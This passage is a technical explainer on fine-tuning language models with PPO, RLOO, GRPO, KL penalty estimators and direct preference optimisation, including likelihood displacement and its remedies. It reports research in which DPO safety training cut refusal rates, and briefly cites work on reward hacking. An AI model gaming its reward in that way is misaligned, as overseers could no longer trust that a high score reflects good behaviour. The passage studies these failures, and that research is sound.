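During step 5 the policy changes while the answers stay the same, so by the second update it is learning from answers that a slightly older policy wrote. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the answer was written. It also limits how far the ratio can usefully move. For a token with advantage Â, it maximises

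min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â],

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it.

| Advantage | Probability now | ρÂ | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Effect of this token on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises its probability |
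| −1 | 0.13 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers its probability |
| −1 | 0.07 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

A token with a positive advantage stops contributing a gradient once its probability rises above 0.12, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability falls below 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum keeps the full gradient, so the update can still correct it. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so updates driven by other tokens can still move a probability outside the range.

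PPO's clip limits how far the policy moves within one iteration, but it resets with every new batch of answers. A policy could therefore stay within the clip at every iteration and still end up very far from where it began. The KL penalty limits this drift by penalising the policy's total distance from the reference policy.

Fine-tuning a language model may not need the clip. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference to the reward. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with four values of λ, and the reward was highest at λ = 1, where noise is greatest. Their explanation is that a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the gradient is less noisy than it is for an agent that starts from random behaviour. Xu and colleagues, who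 wanted to show PPO at its best, also set λ to 1. At that setting the value network only supplies a baseline, so a method that needs less computation might be enough.

### Baselines without a value network

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one. It treats the whole answer as a single action. Lambert explains that leaving out an answer's own reward makes the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient stays unbiased.

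Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to each prompt. From each answer's reward it subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including that answer, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in the answer. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

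Suppose the policy in the example writes four answers, giving A twice, B once and C once. At the start of training the KL penalty is zero, so the reward depends only on the scores.

| Answer | Score | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

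Including an answer's own score in the average matters little. With four answers, the RLOO advantage is always 4/3 of the score's distance from the group average, and a higher learning rate would make up the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it removes the scale of the scores. If the scores were 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the RLOO advantages would shrink tenfold and the GRPO advantages would stay the same. Under GRPO, a prompt whose answers get almost equal scores therefore counts as much as one whose answers differ clearly. This partly offsets the weak gradients that Razin and colleagues found at low reward variance, a result they also extend to the penalised reward, but it also magnifies small differences that may only be noise in the reward model.

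When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often in mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and the reward depends only on whether it is correct. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes keeping only prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

Later versions of GRPO drop some of its other details. The original divides each answer's loss by its length, so it discourages each token of a bad 1,000-token answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of a bad 100-token answer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, leave this out, citing evidence that it biases training. They also note that the proof behind PPO's token-by-token ratios assumes a separate advantage for each token, which GRPO doesn't have. They therefore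 generate new answers for every update, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Without clipping and the division by the standard deviation, GRPO is almost the same as RLOO. According to Lambert, the main remaining difference is where the KL penalty is applied.

### Where the KL penalty enters

Three estimators are commonly used to estimate the KL divergence from samples. In the formulas, ℓ is log(π/π_ref) at the sampled token or answer. The averages and standard deviations below are for the policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, whose true divergence is 0.275.

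| Estimator | Formula | Average | Standard deviation | Average gradient if software differentiates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ℓ | 0.275 | 0.72 | Zero |
| K2 | ℓ²/2 | 0.294 | 0.19 | That of KL(π‖π_ref) |
| K3 | ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1 | 0.275 | 0.21 | That of KL(π_ref‖π) |

K3 has the right average and much less noise than K1, but that doesn't necessarily make it the best choice, because an accurate estimate of the divergence need not have an accurate gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed this, and several open-source projects had got it wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same results for all three estimators.

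The gradient depends on whether the KL estimate goes in the reward or the loss. PPO as described above subtracts K1 from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, which gives the correct gradient. GRPO usually adds K3 to the loss and differentiates it, which leaves out how changing the policy changes which answers it samples. For K1 the omitted part is the entire gradient, so a K1 penalty in the loss adds noise and does not keep the policy close to the reference model. K2 gives the correct gradient in the loss, even though its estimate of the KL is slightly off.

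K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but it penalises the divergence with the two policies swapped. Tang and Munos give the resulting optimum as β π_ref(y|x)/(c − r(x, y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with β = 0.5, this policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75, while the intended optimum gives them 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. A, the worst answer, is about three times as likely as it should be, because the swapped divergence heavily penalises a policy that rarely gives answers the reference policy gives often.

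The choice of gradient matters more when the policy moves further. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the correct gradient and the K3 gradient gave much the same trade-off between reward and divergence. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, so the policy started much further from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the K3 gradient made little progress. Counting each token's effect on the penalties of later tokens, which a token-by-token loss ignores, improved results further. PPO with the penalty in the reward already counts this effect, because a token's advantage includes the rewards that follow.

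In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both places. They used RLOO's baseline to train Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and place | Correct average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
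| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave better models. With β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training topic. For Llama, it averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. A program checked the answers in these runs, so the size of the benefit with a learned reward model is uncertain. But the gradient error is the same with either kind of reward, and putting K1 in the reward needs no extra computation.

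All of this assumes that the current policy generated the answers. With answers from an earlier policy, none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that K2's gradient is then also biased, though generally less than K1's or K3's, and proposes combining K3's value with K2's gradient.

Many developers now avoid the issue by omitting the KL penalty. Lambert says this has become common in training for reasoning, and *Reasoning Curriculum* says the purpose is to encourage exploration. A program that checks answers is harder to mislead than a reward model. But Ahmadian and colleagues consider the penalty crucial with a learned reward model, because answers lose coherence without it.

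Xu and colleagues trained a dialogue model using PPO with different values of the KL penalty coefficient β and measured its quality with a separate reward model. The score was 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 with β = 0.05, 0.718 with β = 0.1 and 0.629 with β = 0.2. The two smaller penalties therefore improved the score slightly, while the largest reduced it well below the score with no penalty.

### Memory and generation

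PPO keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. The policy and the value network take the most room, because training also stores their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. RLOO and GRPO need no value network, which leaves three. If a program checks the answers, the reward model isn't needed either, and without a KL penalty neither is the reference model, so only the policy remains.

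Generating fresh answers also takes a lot of compute. A batch of 512 programs of up to 1,024 tokens each can come to half a million tokens in a single iteration. RLOO and GRPO save memory but need several answers per prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 of their 40 GPUs to generate answers and the other 32 for training. But RLOO learns from every answer it samples, while RAFT fine-tunes the policy on only the best answer in each group. When Ahmadian and colleagues compared the two methods with Pythia as the base model, RLOO with two answers per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four.

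Some developers generate answers on one group of processors while another group trains the policy, so that neither has to wait. The policy then learns from answers generated several updates earlier. In tests with delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that a KL penalty, either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, could stabilise training that was unstable without one.

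### How easily PPO goes wrong

PPO can make a model much worse than it was before training. Xu and colleagues showed this with CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems. The reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Since there was no learned reward model, the failure came from the optimisation itself. The table shows the share of problems that the model solved within five attempts. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

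| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving-average reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, so the size of an update no longer depends on whether success earns a reward of 1 or 10. On the introductory problems, this change alone recovered almost all the performance that baseline PPO had lost, but it did not improve on the fine-tuned model.

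Larger batches probably help because successes are rare. If a model solves 3.9% of competition problems within five attempts, a single attempt succeeds at most 3.9% of the time. A batch of 64 attempts would then contain at most two or three successes on average, and often none. A batch of 512 could average up to 20.

The moving-average reference replaces the frozen copy with one whose parameters slowly follow the policy's. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would hold a fast-improving policy too close to its starting point. Updating the reference weakens the penalty's limit on total drift, as the formula for the optimum shows. Suppose training reaches the optimum for β = 1, and developers then make the result the new reference policy and train again. The second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r) once more, which gives the optimum for β = 0.5. *Gradient Regularization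 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) generalises this, showing that k rounds with β are equivalent to one with β/k. A moving average has a similar effect, but gradually.

However, a lower β explains only part of the benefit. In that paper's experiments, resetting the reference policy led to the same reward-model score as lowering β, as the formula predicts, but to a significantly higher true reward. The path training takes must therefore matter, as well as the optimum it is heading for.

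The three changes mattered far less for dialogue. Baseline PPO had already raised Llama 2 7B's score from 0.532 to 0.706, and all three together brought it only to 0.718. On the programming problems, the effect of PPO with all three changes also depended on model size. It raised the introductory score by 5.8 percentage points for the 34-billion-parameter model and 2.7 for the 13-billion one, but lowered it by 0.6 for the 7-billion one, so PPO seems most fragile when the model rarely succeeds.

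PPO can do badly on dialogue, though. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a Llama model of the same size on the same collection of dialogue preferences, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. GPT-4 preferred their PPO model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers only 32.0% of the time, against 64.1% for RLOO with four answers per prompt. The PPO model's answers averaged about 17 tokens, and RLOO's averaged 61. A plain policy gradient with a value network as baseline but no clipping reached 52.3%. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their own PPO model with the chosen answers, it won 57 of 100 comparisons, lost 22 and tied the rest. The two results are not strictly comparable because the base models were different versions of Llama, but the contrast suggests that a poor result from PPO may reflect its settings more than the algorithm, which affects how much weight to give any experiment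 in which PPO loses to DPO.

Simpler methods have fewer settings to get wrong. RLOO did better than PPO in all three of Ahmadian and colleagues' comparisons, by 10 to 32 percentage points with four answers per prompt. The collapses with K3 in the reward happened in runs that used RLOO's baseline, so removing the value network does not prevent every failure.

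## How direct preference optimisation works and where it breaks

PPO has to sample answers because nobody can compute Z, the total in the formula for the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by rearranging the formula to give the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. They then put that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, so that minimising the loss trains the policy directly.

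### From the optimal policy to the loss

For a reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term needs only two log-probabilities, which language models compute easily. The second is still out of reach. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

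r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) = β log[π*(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π*(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)].

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and puts the difference where the reward-model loss has its score gap:

L = −log σ(β log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)]).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward. Training adjusts the policy so that these rewards predict the labellers' choices as well as possible.

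We can check this with the example of answers A, B and C. The table shows the implicit rewards calculated from the optimal policies for two values of β.

| Answer | True reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Implicit reward | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.04 | −1.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.31 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

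Every implicit reward is the true reward minus β log Z, which is 1.03 when β = 1 and 1.31 when β = 0.5. In both cases, the implicit rewards of neighbouring answers still differ by 1 and those of A and C by 2, so both policies predict the right share of votes for every pair.

Rafailov and colleagues also extended the loss to rankings of several answers, using the Plackett-Luce model. In this model, the probability of a ranking is the probability of picking the top answer from the whole set, times the probability of picking the next from those that remain, and so on. Each factor involves only answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels again.

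### The gradient and the role of β

Write Δ for the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β(1 − σ(Δ)) × [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)].

The reference policy drops out of the brackets because it is frozen. A step against the gradient widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the same weight as in the reward-model loss, and it shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero, every pair has a loss of 0.693 and every weight is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. Without the weight, the push against a rejected answer never weakens, and the answer's log-probability has no lower limit.

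β determines how far the policy must move to match a given preference. If labellers prefer one answer 88% of the time, the implicit rewards should differ by 2, so the log-ratios must differ by 2/β. That is 2 nats for β = 1, 20 nats for β = 0.1 and 200 nats for β = 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference before the gradient weights shrink.

In PPO, β sets the weight of a measured KL divergence, and developers can adjust it during training. Lambert points out that the final KL divergence in DPO is static, because the dataset and the chosen β determine where training leads. This assumes that labellers sometimes disagree. With one label per pair, no finite gap between the two answers' log-ratios minimises the loss, just as with reward models, so the policy keeps changing for as long as training continues. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant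 of DPO, replaces the loss with one that has a finite target. More importantly, the DPO loss doesn't measure the KL divergence over all answers, because it uses the reference policy only in the log-ratios of the two answers in each pair.

### What DPO saves

For each pair, a DPO update needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference policy. The core of the loss takes a few lines of code. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which according to Lambert cuts peak memory by about half. Only the policy then has to stay in memory, whereas PPO may need four networks.

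DPO requires neither a reward model nor a value network. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it needs no baseline because β log Z(x), the term that would serve as one in reinforcement learning, cancels out. In reinforcement learning, developers have to approximate this term, for example with a value network, which can itself be hard to train.

DPO also generates no text during training. Someone still has to write and label the answers in the dataset, but developers can reuse a public dataset many times.

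### When the two routes lead to the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues proved that replacing the reward model with an implicit reward loses nothing in principle. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function leaves the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged, and the result equals β log(π/π_ref) for the policy that is optimal for that reward. No other policy has the same implicit rewards up to a constant for each prompt. If two policies did, the probabilities under one would equal those under the other times a fixed factor for each prompt, and since both sets of probabilities must add up to 1, that factor would have to be 1.

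For DPO and two-stage RLHF to end at the same policy, several conditions have to hold together:

- Labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- β is positive, and the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero.
- The policy can be any distribution over answers, and the reward model can be any function.
- The comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, directly or through other answers, and there are enough votes to reveal the true preference rates.
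- Training finds the best solution on both routes, and the reinforcement learning uses the same β and reference policy.

No real network can represent every distribution over answers, and this alone can make the two routes differ. The requirement that comparisons link all the answers is even further from practice, because a typical dataset has only two of the vast number of possible answers to a prompt. The probabilities must add up to 1, but this determines the implicit rewards only when the data cover all the answers. When the data cover only two, both implicit rewards can fall together while probability moves to other answers.

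### A better loss with a less likely chosen answer

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives each answer in a pair a log-probability of −100. The table shows the starting point and three policies that training could produce.

| Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit rewards | Loss | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −100 | 0 and 0 | 0.693 | Unchanged |
| −90 | −110 | 1 and −1 | 0.127 | 22,000 times more likely |
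| −100 | −120 | 0 and −2 | 0.127 | Unchanged |
| −110 | −130 | −1 and −3 | 0.127 | 22,000 times less likely |

All three moves produce a gap of 2 and the same loss. In the last row, the chosen answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, which makes the answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. The loss has still improved because the rejected answer's log-probability has dropped by 30. Lowering both of a reward model's scores by 1 would have no effect, but in direct preference optimisation the same change moves probability from both answers to others.

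Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it happens when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Displacement is common. Lambert shows it in a DPO run with Olmo 1B, an open model: the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened while the chosen log-probability fell. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found it in Llama 3 8B on test pairs as well, so it is not limited to the training answers. The DPO loss does not determine which outputs gain the displaced probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes one pattern, known as squeezing, in which the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability while outputs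 the model was already confident about gain it.

### Training a model to say No can make it say Yes

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which displacement could do damage. They used prompts that each contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a single token as the answer. After fine-tuning each model on the preferred tokens, they trained it with DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over these runs.

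| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
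| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space. Llama's largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the probability moved to other ways of writing Yes. Gemma's smaller fall, from 0.65 to 0.44, was more serious because some of the probability went to the opposite answer. Tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning.

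Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers or interactions between many training pairs. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred here with one prompt and one-token answers. The results were similar for models trained without the fine-tuning.

### Why similar answers cause displacement

This happens because of how a language model turns its internal state into token probabilities. Each token has a vector of numbers, called its unembedding. The model multiplies this vector by its internal state to get the token's score, or logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. If the token vectors stay fixed, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

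This example uses three made-up vectors with two coordinates each. The first coordinate measures how negative a word is, and the second measures how plain it is. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−1, 1), a direction that is less negative and plainer. The table shows one full step in that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
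| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The loss has fallen because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never". But the subtraction removed much of the negative meaning the two words share, and what remained pointed towards "Yes".

A short calculation shows when this happens for answers of any length. Write g₁ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g₂ for the rejected answer's. A small DPO step changes the weights by s(g₁ − g₂), where s is a small positive number. To a first approximation,

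change in log π(chosen|x) = s(|g₁|² − g₁·g₂),

change in log π(rejected|x) = s(g₁·g₂ − |g₂|²).

The gap grows by s|g₁ − g₂|², which is never negative. The chosen answer still becomes less likely if g₁·g₂ is larger than |g₁|². This can happen only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient, g₂, is larger than the chosen answer's, g₁.

Such overlap is common in public datasets. Yang and colleagues computed these gradients for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback test pairs, and g₁·g₂ was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. In one pair, two sentences about someone getting a drink from a cooler differed in little more than the words "the protagonist".

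Razin and colleagues developed a measure of the risk that needs only one pass through the data. They add up the network's internal states over all the tokens of the chosen answer to get H₁, do the same for the rejected answer to get H₂, and compute

CHES = H₁·H₂ − |H₁|².

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the model's internal states freely, so the researchers tested the score on real data. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

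Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a comparison of only the final internal states. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so Razin and colleagues used a version that corrects for length when filtering data.

Training on one pair can also change the probabilities of answers in other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen answer and another with a similar meaning became more likely, while the rejected answer became less likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to the fact that making a rejected answer less likely can do the same to a similar chosen answer in another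 pair.

### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to train them to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. When both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

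| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training data rewarded only refusal, so the models had not traded safety for helpfulness. The likely explanation is the same as for No and Never. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another very similar one, and some of that probability went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs with two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs with two non-refusals.

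The experiment used small models and a narrow dataset, so the size of the drop may be different with a broad mixture of training data. But the set-up was realistic in that developers often train a model further on its own answers, and a model that already behaves well will usually produce two acceptable answers.

### An optimal policy that gives an unseen answer

Xu and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with one prompt and three answers. The reference policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the first two answers and 0 to the third. The dataset consists of one pair, in which the first answer beats the second.

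| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from two-stage RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log[1 + (b/a)^β]. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not, however the remaining probability is distributed. A policy can therefore be optimal while giving the third answer 90% of the time, even though that answer is not in the dataset and the reference policy never gives it. Two-stage RLHF cannot produce such a policy, because its optimum assigns zero probability to any answer the reference policy never gives. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy two-stage RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is not true.

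The proof of that last part depends on the zero probability, but real language models give every token some probability, however small, and Kim and colleagues note that reference policies generally cover the whole range of possible text. Suppose the reference policy gave the third answer one time in a million. With β = 0.1, if the reward model scored that answer about 1.5 higher than the first, the two-stage route would also give it nine times as often as the first. If no probability is zero, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the two-stage optimum for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well, namely the policy's own implicit reward. The pairs alone therefore allow the same errors in both routes.

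Training may not find a solution even if one exists. If every answer had its own separate parameter, the DPO gradient would leave the third answer's parameter alone, and training from the reference policy would never reach 0.9. Real networks share parameters between answers, so Xu and colleagues tested small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some answers it had not seen, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

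This smaller effect does carry over to language models. In the single-token experiments, Yes was the third answer when the data compared only No and Never. PPO is partly protected because it samples from the policy. If an unseen answer becomes more likely, it appears in the batches, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty counts against it. The reward model may still score it wrongly, but the penalty grows as the answer gains probability. Standard DPO never evaluates such an answer, though online DPO can, because it adds new answers from the policy to the data.

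### When displacement is harmless

Training should sometimes lower the probability of chosen answers. In the example with A, B and C, labellers prefer B to A in 73% of votes, but the optimal policy for β = 0.5 lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.16 because C is better than B.

A large fall in an answer's probability can also come from a small change per token. If the answer that became 22,000 times less likely has 200 tokens, its log-probability has fallen by an average of 0.05 per token, so a typical token has gone from a probability of 61% to 58%. No particular long answer is likely to appear word for word anyway, so the fall matters only if the answers that replace it are worse.

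Razin and colleagues say that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has improved many models. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among recent models whose training included DPO, and Liquid AI's LFM2 was trained with a variant that corrects for length. Displacement seems most dangerous when there are only a few kinds of answer and the alternative to a good one is a bad one, as with refusals. Developers cannot tell harmless from harmful displacement by the log-probabilities alone, so they have to sample from the trained model and check what it writes.

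### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy is to add a loss term that rewards a high log-probability for the chosen answer, as supervised fine-tuning does. In the example with log-probabilities of −100, adding −0.01 × log π(chosen|x) gives a total loss of 1.03 if the chosen answer rises to −90 and 1.23 if it falls to −110, so the two moves are no longer equal. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes an early version called Smaug, designed for pairs that differ by only a few edits. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals.

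Filtering the data worked better in that experiment, raising refusal rates by more than the added term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores after correcting for length, most of which contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is wasteful, especially when people have labelled it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may contain useful information even if they are unsuitable for a loss based on the gap. Another option is to collect pairs with clearer contrasts. When Razin and colleagues used answers from a wide range of models, with labels from people, the chosen answers became more likely and refusals did not fall.

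DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a constant c slightly below 1, so lowering that answer's probability reduces the loss by less. With c = 0.95, the example's loss is 0.133 if the chosen and rejected log-probabilities move to −90 and −110, and 0.146 if they move to −110 and −130. A smaller c does more to keep the chosen answers' probabilities from falling, but the model then ranks fewer test pairs correctly. Values above 1 are dangerous, as Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text with c = 1.05.

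Yang and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a judge model marks out of ten.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, c = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, c = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, c = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, c rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

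The best setting for each model beat DPO, but it differed between models, and some of the gain may be luck because 16 settings were tried per model. At c = 0.95, perplexity on the chosen test answers was 4.5 with DPO-Shift and 19.0 with DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so a typical token of a chosen answer had a probability of 22% instead of 5%. Yet DPO-Shift's MT-Bench score was no higher than DPO's for either model, which supports the view that much displacement is harmless. DPO-Shift did better when a judge compared its answers directly with DPO's, but that judge also saw a reference answer from the dataset and considered how close each answer was to it.

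*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the divergence from which DPO derives its loss. If t is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the KL divergence is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × t log t over all answers. The function t log t has a negative minimum at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. This does no harm when the sum covers every answer, because the total can't be negative. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss follows from an objective that sums the penalty only over the answers in the dataset. That penalty is smallest when each of those answers has 37% of its reference probability. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimum of this objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

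Their remedy is to replace t log t with another function f, which makes the implicit reward β times the slope of f at t. The derivation works only if this slope goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. To resist displacement, f must also not have its minimum below t = 1. They prove that this second condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, for which the implicit reward is β(log t)/t. When an answer's log-probability falls by 2.2 and β is 0.1, its implicit reward is −0.22 in DPO and about −2 in SquaredPO. A small fall in the rejected answer's log-probability therefore creates a large gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, and the pair's weight fades before either answer's probability has moved far.

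Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those from the model before training. They also tested χPO, an earlier method that adds a second penalty alongside the KL divergence.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

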